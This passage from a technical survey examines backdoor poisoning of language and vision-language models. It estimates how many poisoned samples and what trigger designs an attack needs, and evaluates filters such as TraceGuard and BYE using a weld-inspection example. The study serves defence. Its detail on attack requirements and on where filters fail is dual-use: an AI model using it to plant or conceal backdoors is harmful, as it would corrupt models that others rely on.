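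That crowding might even hinder the attacker. When Souly and colleagues continued the pre-training of another language model, they needed more poisoned samples if they packed them densely into batches. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the backdoor. But their batches held 1,024 samples, at least a tenth of them poisoned in these tests, so the effect may not appear with one or two poisoned samples in a batch of 16.

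They also fitted an equation to the Llama results. With K for the poison count and N for the size of the set, it is

$$\text{ASR}=0.86\,N^{-0.86^{K}}$$

The exponent shrinks towards zero as K grows, so N matters less and less. The table gives the ASR that the equation predicts.

| Poisoned samples | Set of 1,000 | Set of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
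| 50 | 86% | 85% |

According to this equation, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned samples to get the same result in a fine-tuning set a hundred times larger. A small set is still noticeably easier to poison for an attacker who can supply only five or ten samples. The equation is a rough guide. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the data equally well, and its output never exceeds 86%, although the model described above reached 96%.

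The order of the samples can make small sets easier to poison. When all the poison came at the end of training, fewer poisoned samples were enough after 1,000 clean samples than after 10,000. When it all came at the beginning, later clean training weakened the backdoor, almost removing it after 100,000 samples. A small set has less clean training to raise the number of poisoned samples needed or to weaken the backdoor afterwards. Most trainers shuffle their data, though, and the main results are for shuffled sets.

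Souly and colleagues also trained models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In every case, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, and 100 were too few. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

These results are evidence against the idea that small sets are easier to poison because each poisoned sample makes up a larger share. Small sets still aren't safe, since 50 to 90 poisoned samples would fit easily into a set of 1,000. The sample counts don't carry over to VLMs, because all the triggers were text. *BackdoorVLM* found that a small image patch failed as a trigger with 200 poisoned samples, while a rare word worked with 200 or fewer.

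### When clean data strengthens the backdoor

Adding clean samples can even help the attacker. In one experiment from *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and it never answered Michael in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, it answered him in German 72.0% of the time.

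Their explanation is that every poisoned sample contained both the number task and the name, so the model couldn't tell which of them went with the German-speaking source. The clean lists contained the task without the name, which left the name as the distinguishing feature. They describe this with a simple regression model. If K is the number of poisoned samples and M the number of clean ones, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

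$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/K+c/(a+qM)}$$

Here q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50 and c = 1,500), L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned samples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 closely matched clean samples are added. The number of poisoned samples limits L to at most 1/(1 + c/K), and the clean data determines how close L gets to that limit.

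The weld attacker would not necessarily prefer a larger set. The German test measured whether a behaviour spread from number lists to ordinary conversation, which is harder than repeating an answer on the kind of input that was poisoned. Clarke and colleagues also trained a small classifier of handwritten digits to read the digits 0 to 4 as 7 whenever they carried a white patch. The patch almost always worked on new examples of those digits, with or without extra clean data. Extra clean data strengthened the attack only on digits that the attacker had never poisoned. With 500 poisoned samples, the patch made the classifier read 9.8% of these as 7, and adding 9,000 clean samples of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%.

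Too much clean data weakened the effect in their language-model experiments. The backdoor began to fade once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned sample. A set of 5,000 with 50 poisoned samples would already be below that level with batches of 16. Souly and colleagues saw no comparable decline, but their poisoned samples showed the model the attacker's answer directly, whereas the number lists gave it only a weak statistical signal.

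### What the VLM experiments can and can't separate

No published experiment on a VLM appears to hold the number of poisoned samples fixed while changing the number of clean ones. Studies mostly raise the poisoning rate and the number of poisoned samples together, so they show how many poisoned samples were enough in one fine-tuning set, but not whether fewer would be enough in a smaller set.

Tao and colleagues tested the smallest amounts of poison, altering 1, 5, 9 or 92 of 9,198 captioned images. With one of their two jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate was 60.0%, 62.5%, 61.4% and 83.5%, respectively. With the other it was 0.0%, 8.3%, 0.0% and 28.1%, while a model trained on clean captions scored 8.8%. The choice of prompt affected the rate far more than increasing the number of poisoned images from one to nine.

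If attacks fail at a low poisoning rate on a small fine-tuning set, that doesn't show the rate is safe, because the same rate would put more poisoned samples in a larger set. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 3,000 samples. They poisoned half of the samples in their main experiments and also tested lower rates. The attacks worked at 1%, which is 30 samples, and all failed at 0.1%, which is only three. In a set of 100,000, a rate of 0.1% would be 100 samples.

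*BackdoorVLM* compared poison rates of about 1% and 5%, always with 20,000 clean samples. The table gives the ASR (%) for a small image patch on LLaVA-1.5-7B. In every row, the researchers trained the language model and the projection.

| Poisoned samples and training method | Refusal | Injection | Jailbreak | Concept | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, full training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 17.1 | 0.6 |
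| 1,000, full training | 99.3 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 64.8 | 59.5 |
| 1,000, LoRA | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 82.3 | 93.6 |

The patch was nearly useless with 200 poisoned samples and highly effective with 1,000. The poisoning rate also rose fivefold, so either the count or the rate could explain the change. Training again with 200 poisoned samples and only 4,000 clean ones would help to settle which. If the patch still failed, the low count would be the likely reason.

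The results for Shadowcast, the clean-label attack, differ more than the poisoning rate or the number of poisoned samples can explain. The original attack on the politicians succeeded with 50 poisoned samples beside 3,500 clean ones (1.4%). *BackdoorVLM* used 200 beside 20,000 (1%) to try to make the model call cars bananas, and the ASR was 0.0% on both models tested. *BackdoorVLM* attributes this to Shadowcast being suited to concepts of a similar kind. The benchmark's training set also included correctly described cars, which would have worked against the poison.

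When Tran and Nguyen increased the attacker's own data from 1,000 to 3,000 samples, Phantasia's attack success rate rose only from 20.42% to 20.51% on captions and from 73.07% to 73.27% on questions. They conclude that the attack needs very few resources, but 1,000 was the smallest number they tried, so the results don't show how few samples would be enough. Their attacker also controls the training.

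The design of the trigger can matter more than the poisoning rate or the number of poisoned samples. In the VL-Trojan experiments, the same number of poisoned samples failed with an ordinary patch but nearly always worked with an optimised one. A claim such as "50 samples are enough" therefore means little unless it also specifies the trigger, the attacker's goal and the parts of the model that the victim trains.

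As the fine-tuning set shrinks, a fixed number of poisoned samples makes up a larger share of it, and the poisoning eventually becomes easy to notice. *BackdoorVLM* found little loss of ordinary performance when 1% of the samples were poisoned. But in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), a model trained only on poisoned samples became much worse at its ordinary task. Fifty poisoned samples in a set of 60 would probably damage the model so badly that the owner would notice before deploying it.

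### Repeated passes and memorisation

A small set may be easier to poison because of how people train on it. If a trainer makes E passes over data with K poisoned samples, the model processes poisoned samples EK times, however many clean samples there are. In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, for example, a poison rate of 1% means 50 poisoned samples beside 5,000 clean ones. Over three passes, the models processed poisoned samples 150 times.

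A trainer may instead fix the number of updates. With S updates, batches of B samples and a poison rate r, the number of poisoned samples processed is

$$S\,B\,r$$

and so depends on the rate. Take 3,000 updates with batches of 16, which process 48,000 samples in all. Fifty poisoned samples would come up 4,800 times in a set of 500 but only 48 times in a set of 50,000. A trainer who keeps the updates fixed while the set shrinks therefore gives the same poison many more chances to act. Souly and colleagues made a single pass in their fine-tuning experiments, so their results don't cover this case.

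Repeating a poisoned sample probably strengthens the attack less than adding a new one. Once the model gives the attacker's answer on a poisoned photograph, its error there is close to zero and further passes change little. To check whether extra training alone could explain their result, Clarke and colleagues trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many updates as the largest mixture had needed, and the model still never answered in German.

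Many passes can also lead a model to memorise the poisoned photographs instead of learning the trigger. Memorisation is enough for ImgTrojan, because the attacker later shows the model the same picture that was in the training set, and this may be why a single image could work. The weld attack fails if the model has only memorised the 20 poisoned photographs, because the mark has to work on welds that the model has never seen.

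Very small amounts of poison can teach a model to repeat details from its training data or to produce new ones of the same kind. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of poisoning attacks on language models, included an attack that made models insert particular kinds of detail into their answers. After training on ten poisoned examples containing seven different years, models inserted 39 different years on average, most of which were not in the poison. When the details were people's names, the models mostly repeated two or three names from training.

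### Narrow tasks and few contributors

Small sets often serve a single narrow task, which can help an attacker. Answers in such tasks are usually short, and in *PoisonForge* the ASR fell steadily as the attacker's target text got longer. The false answer "no defect" is only two words. The clean samples also resemble the poisoned ones, which provides the contrast that Clarke and colleagues found helps a model learn a trigger. In one of their tests, a language model gave misaligned answers under the trigger 15.7% of the time when the clean data closely matched the poisoned task, and 6.0% of the time when the clean data consisted of mathematics problems.

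Correctly labelled cracked welds in the clean data can also protect the owner, because they should weaken a clean-label attack like Shadowcast. A narrow task has these features whatever the size of its fine-tuning set, so they would be present with 50,000 weld photographs as well as with 500.

The number of contributors may matter more than the number of samples. If C people supply equal parts of a set and one of them is dishonest, the attacker controls up to

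$$K=\frac{N}{C}$$

samples. A set of 500 from five photographers exposes its owner to 100 poisoned samples, while a set of 50,000 from 1,000 photographers exposes its owner to 50. Here the small set is worse on both count and rate. With ten contributors in each case, the large set would be exposed to 5,000 poisoned samples and the small one to 50.

Small specialised sets plausibly have fewer contributors, but none of these studies measured this. Souly and colleagues point out that as a set grows, each new source gives an attacker another place to insert poison, while the number of poisoned samples needed stays nearly the same. Someone who scrapes 50,000 images from thousands of websites has to trust more strangers than someone who commissions 500 from a colleague. The plant operator, who bought all 1,000 photographs from one contractor, would gain little from buying more from the same source.

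### LoRA and the size of the update

People who fine-tune on small sets often use LoRA, so a weakness caused by LoRA could be mistaken for one caused by the small set. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on language models. They concluded that LoRA is more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, which is meant only to make the model less accurate, but more resistant to backdoors.

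Their theory measures how far an update on one sample changes the model's output on another. If the two samples reach a layer as vectors h and h′, the layer's own contribution under full fine-tuning depends on hᵀh′. At the start of LoRA training it depends on

$$h^\top A^\top A\,h'$$

where A is the smaller LoRA matrix that acts on the layer's input. A has only s rows, far fewer than the length of h, so it discards most directions in which two inputs could differ. Liang and colleagues argue that this leaves less room for a separate rule about a trigger. It also gives the model a simpler boundary between ordinary answers, which bad data can distort more easily.

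The argument about backdoors has two weaknesses. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network in which only one layer uses LoRA. Also, LoRA's random matrix A shrinks the directions of the trigger mark and the crack by the same factor on average. That would slow the learning of both, and a trainer can make up for it with a higher learning rate.

The *BackdoorVLM* results don't show the predicted resistance either. In the table above, LoRA gave a higher ASR than full training for all five goals. That comparison used one trigger at one poison rate, and *BackdoorVLM* notes that each method would need its own settings for a fair comparison. When the researchers also trained the vision encoder, LoRA's ASR for concept substitution was 21.1%, compared with 77.1% for full training. Clarke and colleagues tried LoRA ranks from 1 to 64 on one of their language models, and it learned the backdoor at every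 rank. A low rank is therefore not a dependable defence, but there is also little reason to think that LoRA makes small sets easier to backdoor.

### A small set is easier to inspect

The owner of a small fine-tuning set can check every sample by hand, but few people would do this for a set of 50,000. At ten seconds per sample, checking 500 samples takes about 83 minutes, checking 5,000 takes about 14 hours, and checking 50,000 takes about 139 hours.

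Even a quick spot check works much better on a small set. If a set contains 50 poisoned samples and the owner checks 20 samples at random, the chance that at least one of the 20 is poisoned is 88% in a set of 500, 18% in a set of 5,000 and 2% in a set of 50,000. The chance of finding poison this way depends almost entirely on the proportion of samples that are poisoned, even if the attack's success depends mainly on their number. An attacker who needs 50 poisoned samples would prefer to hide them in a large set, if they can get them into one.

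If 20 of the 1,000 weld photographs were poisoned, a random check of 100 would include at least one of them 88% of the time. The check would take the operator 17 minutes, and finding a single cracked weld labelled "no defect" would be reason enough to check the rest. The same check would probably miss clean-label poison, though.

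## Can poisoned samples be found before training?

When checking by hand would miss the poison or take too long, the owner of a training set can use a filter, a program that scores every sample and removes the suspicious ones. Some filters first fine-tune a model on the suspect data and then examine that model. The filters in this section need only the data and a few public models, so the owner can run them before training.

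*Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) found that when CLIP was trained from scratch, poisoned pairs could no longer be separated from clean ones after one pass over the data, because training moves the embedding of each poisoned picture closer to that of its false caption. Filtering early avoids this problem.

### Checking each picture against its text

The simplest filter computes the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for a picture and its text, and drops the pair if it is too low. *T-MARS* (2023) reports that LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, excludes every pair that scored below 0.281. People usually use this filter to get better captions rather than for security, but a poisoned picture with a plainly wrong caption also gets a low score.

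CLIP can also read text in images, so a pair can score highly if words from the caption appear in the picture, whatever else the picture shows. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) reduces this effect by scoring a mirror image of the picture, in which CLIP reads the words much less well but still recognises the scene.

*VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a VLM to check whether each picture matches its label. For a picture labelled "airplane", a language model writes questions that follow from the label, such as whether the object is designed to fly. The VLM answers these from the picture, along with two general prompts, such as a request for a short description. VDC removes the sample if fewer than half of the answers fit the label.

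On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, VDC removed 99.9% of the poisoned images and 2.75% of the clean ones, averaged over six kinds of trigger. A classifier trained on the remaining images responded to the trigger 1.6% of the time, compared with 98.0% without filtering. The detection rates barely changed when the poison rate fell from 9% to 0.9%, because VDC checks each image separately. On a harder set of ten dog breeds, it removed 98.7% of the poisoned images and 4.1% of the clean ones.

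All the poisoned images in those tests had false labels. Zhu and colleagues say that VDC isn't suitable for clean-label attacks, and similarity filtering has the same weakness. Both methods compare each image with its text, and in a clean-label sample the image and text appear to match.

Li and colleagues tested both filters on *Shadowcast*. The similarity filter removed none of the poison. VDC removed 14.0% of it and 23.4% of the clean samples, so filtering increased the poison's share of the training set.

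### What poisoned samples must have in common

Li and colleagues designed TraceGuard around the fact that an attack works only if the poisoned samples together push the model towards the same wrong behaviour. Each poisoned sample can look ordinary on its own. Clean samples push the model in many different directions. They argue that an attacker who removed every sign of this joint push would also weaken the attack.

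The mathematics is simplest for one layer of the network. Write h_i for the vector that sample i sends into the layer, u_i for the gradient of the loss at the layer's output, and G_i for the resulting gradient of the layer's weights. Two samples change the weights in similar directions to the extent that

$$\langle G_i,G_j\rangle=\langle h_i,h_j\rangle\,\langle u_i,u_j\rangle$$

is large. The first factor is large when the layer receives similar inputs, and the second when both samples push its output the same way. Samples that share a trigger and a target answer should score highly on both.

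Before training, the defender has no gradients and doesn't know which samples are poisoned. TraceGuard therefore looks for shared patterns in the data, such as a repeated phrase or a group of samples whose pictures resemble one concept and whose texts describe another. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this step is an empirical prediction, which their mathematics doesn't guarantee.

Five attacks were weakened to varying degrees without changing the poison rate. The stronger an attack was, the more its samples stood out on TraceGuard's measurements. CLIP similarity was far less useful. Even for the strongest versions of the attacks, a CLIP similarity threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs caught at most 13% of poisoned pairs.

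The theory doesn't fully explain the method's success, though. For the Text-Guided Backdoor attack, TraceGuard's measurements correlated little with the estimated effect of each sample on training (between −0.05 and 0.26). Yet removing the samples TraceGuard chose stopped the attack almost as well as removing all the poisoned samples.

### Comparing neighbourhoods

TraceGuard's basic measurement, Neighbor Support, takes the k samples whose pictures are most similar to sample i's picture and checks whether their texts are similar too. With g for the text encoder, y_i for the sample's text and N_x(i) for those k neighbours, it is

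$$S_{x\to y}(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_x(i)}\langle g(y_i),g(y_j)\rangle$$

A second version does the reverse, finding the k samples whose texts are nearest to sample i's text and averaging the similarity between sample i's picture and their pictures. TraceGuard uses k = 10 and gets its vectors from a frozen CLIP model.

In an invented example with k = 3, a clean-label poison in the weld set pairs the text "The weld is sound" with a photograph of a sound weld, which the attacker has altered so that the encoder places it among cracked welds. The three nearest photographs show cracked welds, and their texts have similarities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.55 to "The weld is sound", so the image-to-text support is 0.55. The three texts nearest to "The weld is sound" also describe sound welds, and their photographs have similarities of 0.72, 0.68 and 0.70 to the altered one, so the support in the other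 direction is 0.70. For an unaltered photograph of a sound weld, the two values might be 0.95 and 0.90.

TraceGuard has four other measurements:

- **Image-Text Support Gap** is the drop in similarity from one kind of data to the other for the same neighbours. If the altered photograph has an average similarity of 0.92 to its nearest photographs, the gap is 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37. The method computes the gap in both directions and keeps the larger.
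- **Neighbor Disagreement** compares two routes through the data. Going from the altered photograph to its image neighbours, and then to their text neighbours, leads to cracked welds. Going to text neighbours first leads to sound ones.
- **Text-Span Frequency** is the share of the training set that contains the most common short phrase in the sample's text.
- **Text-Span Erasure Gain** is the largest increase in image-to-text support from deleting one phrase. An advertising slogan at the end of a caption could raise both this measurement and the frequency.

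No single measurement works for every attack. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean samples, Neighbor Disagreement caught 90% of Shadowcast's poisoned samples and 9% of Text-Guided Backdoor's, while Text-Span Frequency caught 2% of Shadowcast's and 100% of Text-Guided Backdoor's.

Neighbor Support could also miss the 20 marked photographs in the original weld example. If the mark makes them one another's nearest neighbours, their matching false answers will produce high support. The text measurements may not help either, because hundreds of clean photographs also have the answer "no defect". However, repetitive text doesn't always prevent detection. In a test on CIFAR-10 with only class names as text, TraceGuard found all the poison from an attack called PoisonedEncoder, but also removed 10.0% of the clean images.

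### Deciding how much to remove

The measurements have different scales, so TraceGuard converts them into five rankings, each based on a single measurement or a combination. A sample's score is the number of rankings that place it in the top 10%, so scores range from 0 to 5 and average 0.5. A rare but clean photograph may rank highly once, while a poisoned one is more likely to do so several times.

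TraceGuard then picks the ranking whose top samples also do best in the others, and tries cutting it at fixed points from 1% to 70%. For each cut p, it computes the contrast c, which is the average count above the cut minus the average below it. It chooses the cut with the highest value of

$$p\,(c-2)$$

among those with a contrast of at least 1. The table shows three possible cuts for a set of 1,000 photographs, with invented counts above the cut.

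| Share removed | Average count above cut | Average count below cut | Contrast | p(c − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.5 | 0.42 | 4.08 | 0.042 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 0.32 | 3.68 | 0.084 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0.22 | 2.78 | 0.078 |

Here TraceGuard would select 50 photographs. If the set contained 20 poisoned ones, at least 30 of those 50 would be clean.

TraceGuard can then replace this selection with another group of samples. One candidate is every sample containing a phrase that is common in the selection but rare in the whole set. Another is a small group that scores highest on a measurement, if the scores drop sharply just below it. Among the candidates that meet its conditions, TraceGuard removes the one with the highest contrast. On MP-Nav, this step raised the share of poisoned samples found from 5.0% to 100% and cut the share of clean samples removed from 20.1% to 4.4%.

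These rules always end with some samples to remove, even when the set contains no poison.

### Results on 19 attacks

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on 19 attack configurations: eight on image-text training, nine on fine-tuning generative VLMs and two originally designed for image encoders. The training sets ranged from 512 to 591,753 samples. The table shows the poison recall and clean false-positive rate, in per cent, for some of the attacks on generative VLMs and the average across all 19 configurations.

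| Attack | CLIP similarity | VDC | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast | 0.0 / 5.2 | 14.0 / 23.4 | 100.0 / 7.4 |
| MP-Nav | 0.0 / 5.1 | 0.0 / 23.4 | 100.0 / 4.4 |
| BadMLLM | 6.5 / 4.4 | 11.6 / 7.8 | 99.5 / 16.2 |
| VL-Trojan | 96.6 / 4.6 | 86.2 / 16.2 | 100.0 / 9.6 |
| TrojVLM | 6.6 / 3.5 | 18.4 / 20.1 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| Average of all 19 | 36.5 / 4.6 | 46.9 / 23.0 | 98.4 / 5.4 |

Training on the filtered data reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by 97.0 percentage points on Shadowcast, 93.7 on MP-Nav and 95.5 on BadMLLM, a backdoor that adds the attacker's content to a VLM's answers. After filtering, the attack metric was at most 1% for 13 of the 19 attacks. Two attacks had hardly worked without a filter, so their results are little evidence of how well the defence works.

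For BadCLIP++, an attack on CLIP's image-text training, the attack success rate was 4.2% after TraceGuard, compared with 88.8% after removing the same number of samples at random. The benefit therefore didn't come simply from training on less data.

Filtering reduced clean performance by 18.8 points on Shadowcast and 14.2 on MP-Nav. The mistaken removal of clean samples wasn't the main cause. In a separate run on Shadowcast, clean accuracy fell from 90.2% to 72.0% with TraceGuard. When Li and colleagues put the clean samples back and removed only the poison TraceGuard had found, accuracy fell to 69.7%. They conclude that removing the poison itself changes what the model learns. The poison may also have raised scores on the clean test somewhat, as it did on Jian and Yang's test.

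Removing most of the poison did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison from ToxicTextCLIP, an attack on the text that CLIP learns from, but the ASR rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a follow-up run, removing only the poison that TraceGuard had found left an ASR of 79.0%, while removing all of it reduced the ASR to 1.6%. The 78 poisoned samples that the filter missed, out of about 900 implied by the published percentages, were therefore enough to sustain the attack. If an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned samples, as Souly and colleagues found for text models, the number left behind matters more than the percentage removed.

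### Where TraceGuard fails

TraceGuard's results can change sharply with the training set. When Li and colleagues varied the poison rate of BadCLIP++, TraceGuard missed all the poison at each of the four nonzero rates below 5%, even though it removed 10% of the data each time. Yet it found all the BadCLIP++ poison in the main comparison, where the removal figures suggest that only about 0.3% of the training set was poisoned. A low poison rate therefore can't fully explain the misses, and the mix of samples probably matters too.

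Higher poison rates didn't always make detection easier. TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poison at a 20% poison rate and reduced the ASR from 99.2% to 4.0%. With another attack, Concept-Guided Backdoor, it found all the poison at 10% but only 3.4% of it at 20%. With TokenSwap, it found all the poison at 25% but removed half the training set, including a third of the clean samples.

On training sets with no poison, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the samples when they all came from one source and 20% when they came from a mixture of four. In the mixture, it removed 41.4% of the samples from one source and 5.7% from another. Someone who adds a few hundred specialised photographs to a general dataset could lose many of the photographs that the task most needs. Because TraceGuard removes samples even from clean data, a removal isn't evidence that anyone poisoned the data.

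The choice of encoder matters even more. Li and colleagues repeated the detection tests with four other encoders, without changing the filter's settings. Averaging their results over the 19 attacks gives these figures:

| Encoder | Average poison recall | Recall on Shadowcast | Recall on MP-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 72% | 3% | 0% |
| CLIP RN50 | 67% | 2% | 0% |
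| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| SigLIP Base | 28% | 100% | 0% |

OpenCLIP's two perfect scores also meant losing about half the clean samples. New settings for each encoder might improve these results, but the headline figure of 98.4% clearly depends on the default encoder. For clean-label attacks, this may be partly because altered pixels move an image's vector in some encoders and not in others. A defender wouldn't know in advance which encoder would reveal the poison.

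The filter can also fail when a dataset contains several attacks, because it removes only one group of suspicious samples. In a dataset with four attacks, it found at least 90% of the poisoned samples from three of them but almost none from BadCLIP++. When the dataset contained only BadCLIP++ and a simple patch backdoor, it found all the BadCLIP++ samples but only 4.7% of the patch backdoor samples.

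Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how TraceGuard worked. Varying the poisoned text didn't hide BadCLIP++ or MP-Nav, and changing the images to avoid detection reduced both attacks' success to below 10% even without a filter. This supports the idea that hiding the shared pattern weakens the attack. Text-Guided Backdoor was an exception, as one adaptation reduced the poison recall from 100% to 12.7% and raised the ASR after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. Without filtering, the adapted attack was no weaker on average, although its success varied widely between training runs.

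TraceGuard is a September 2026 preprint, and all these results come from its developers. They used the same settings for all 19 attacks, which is a better test than tuning the filter for each one. But they chose both the settings and the attacks, and they plan to release the code only after a journal or conference accepts the paper. The encoder results make an independent test especially important.

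### Duplicates, reviewers and records

Removing duplicates is sensible, but its effect on poisoning is largely unmeasured. It should help against the medical-form attack, which needs many near-copies of one document, but should do little against 20 different photographs with the same mark.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) used deduplication only to prepare data for other filters. Its training set contained 5,040 clean mathematics examples and 100 poisoned ones, all text. After deduplication, the researchers set three anomaly detectors to flag 2% of the samples. Most of the detector versions tested found no poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, a measure that combines recall with the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, which means it found roughly 38 of the 100 poisoned examples.

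Human reviewers find some kinds of poisoned samples more easily than others. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan et al., 2022) compared people with automated methods on CIFAR-10. People did much better than the automated methods when the attacker had changed the labels, although they still missed many poisoned images. They did only about as well as random selection when the attacker had changed just the pixels.

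If a reviewer lets even one poisoned sample into a detector's set of clean reference images, the detector can miss most of the poison. One detector that Zeng and colleagues tested found 99.95% of the poisoned samples when all 100 reference images were clean, but only 3.11% when one of them was poisoned.

Text can be hard to review too. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) describes a pilot in which six machine-learning PhD students looked for suspicious samples among 100 sentences, one of them poisoned. The students had read the paper and had unlimited time, but couldn't see the labels. Only two found the poisoned sentence. The researchers draw no conclusions from such a small test.

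Another check uses provenance records, which show where each file came from and who has changed it. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) proposes them as a defence, but none of the filtering studies here measures how much they help. A digital signature can show that nobody altered a photograph after the contractor signed it, but a dishonest contractor could sign a poisoned photograph.

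Knowing who supplied each photograph could still make a filter's results more useful. Suppose ten photographers each supply 100 weld photographs and one of them poisons 20. At TraceGuard's average rates, the filter would flag about five photographs from each honest photographer and 24 from the dishonest one. The operator could then set aside everything from that person, including any poison the filter had missed. A high count would justify suspicion but not prove poisoning, because an honest photographer with an unusual camera or unusual welds could have just as many photographs flagged.

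## Can the fine-tuned model show which samples were poisoned?

The owner can fine-tune a model on the suspect set and examine how it processes each sample, instead of filtering the data based on a prediction of what a model would learn from it. If the model has learned to rely on the mark in the 20 marked photographs, it should process them differently from the other 980, even when they look normal to a person and their embeddings from a public encoder are not unusual.

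### Train, inspect, remove and train again

BYE and TCAP, two filters for generative VLMs, use the fine-tuned model to look for poisoned samples. The owner fine-tunes the model on the whole suspect set, runs it on every training sample, and records the model's attention across the input. A statistical rule picks out the samples with unusual attention. The owner removes them and fine-tunes again on the rest. Neither method needs a trusted clean set or labelled examples of poison.

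The first model is unsafe to deploy because it will contain any backdoor that the data could teach. The inspection works only if the model has learned to use the mark, since otherwise it would probably not treat the marked photographs differently. Poisoned samples that fail to implant a backdoor in the first run can therefore pass the filter, and they might implant one later if the owner trains for longer or at a higher learning rate.

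The second run should start from the original model. With LoRA, the owner can easily do this by discarding the first set of added matrices and training new ones. Liu and colleagues' published algorithm for TCAP, read literally, continues training the poisoned model on the filtered data. Training on the clean samples would then have to remove the backdoor, which is harder than avoiding it from the start.

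The procedure roughly doubles the computation needed for training. With three passes over 1,000 weld photographs, the first run processes 3,000 samples. The inspection processes another 1,000, but the model only has to begin each answer. If the filter removes exactly the 20 poisoned photographs, the second run processes 2,940. The weld operator could probably accept this, but a provider that fine-tunes models for thousands of customers might not want to train each one twice. *PurMM* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the heavy resource demands of training-stage defences as one reason for working on deployed models instead.

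The inspection also needs the model's internal attention weights. A customer who only uploads files to a fine-tuning service can't see these, so the provider would have to run the filter.

### Attention that collapses onto a patch

The language model in a generative VLM has many layers, each with several attention heads. Before the model produces a token, every head assigns each earlier token a weight that sets how much information the head takes from it. Each head's weights add up to 1.

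Rong and colleagues introduced BYE, short for "Believe Your Eyes", in May 2025. It looks at the moment when the model is about to begin its answer. For each layer, it averages the heads' weights on the image tokens and measures how widely they are spread, using the entropy

$$H^{(l)}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t^{(l)}\log a_t^{(l)}$$

where a_t is the share of layer l's attention to the image that goes to image token t, and T is the number of image tokens. With four image patches and a quarter of the attention on each, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. With all the attention on one patch it is 0, and with 97% on one patch and 1% on each of the others it is 0.17.

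LLaVA-1.5 divides a picture into 576 patches, so the entropy of a layer's attention over them can be as high as 6.36. The main trigger in Rong and colleagues' tests was a black square at the centre of the picture, one sixteenth as wide as the picture's shorter side. On a square picture, it would touch only four patches. A layer that attended only to those four would have an entropy of at most 1.39.

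Their attention maps show that the model's attention spreads over the relevant parts of a clean picture but concentrates on the square in a poisoned one. They call this "attention collapse", and it appears in only some layers. Jiang and colleagues describe the same pattern, with attention that looks normal in early layers and concentrates on the trigger in deeper ones. The two papers share a lead author and used the same two models, so this is not quite independent confirmation.

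BYE has to find the informative layers without knowing which samples are poisoned. In each layer, it fits a mixture of two bell curves to the entropies of all the training samples, and then computes

$$\frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}$$

from the means μ and standard deviations σ of the two groups. It keeps the layers that score at least 2. In an invented example, one group has a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the other has a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The score is 1.2/0.5 = 2.4, so BYE keeps that layer. It then averages each sample's entropy over the layers it has kept, fits another two-group mixture to the averages, and removes every sample in the group with the lower entropy.

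Rong and colleagues tested BYE on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, using training sets of 6,218 to 10,000 samples with a tenth of each set poisoned. The last column of the table is calculated from the published recall.

| Model and dataset | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Poisoned samples missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, science questions | 97.32 | 0.05 | 33 of 622 |
| LLaVA, diagram questions | 87.85 | 0.00 | 136 of 1,000 |
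| LLaVA, photo captions | 82.80 | 1.40 | 197 of 1,000 |
| LLaVA, satellite images | 99.90 | 0.00 | 6 of 1,000 |
| InternVL, science questions | 97.12 | 8.97 | 13 of 622 |
| InternVL, diagram questions | 92.13 | 6.87 | 90 of 1,000 |
| InternVL, photo captions | 76.60 | 12.40 | 180 of 1,000 |
| InternVL, satellite images | 99.76 | 7.18 | 2 of 1,000 |

Clean performance changed by less than three points in every case. Dropping a fifth of the samples at random hardly helped, and the attack still succeeded 97.12% of the time on the science questions with LLaVA. At least 92% of the samples that BYE removed were poisoned.

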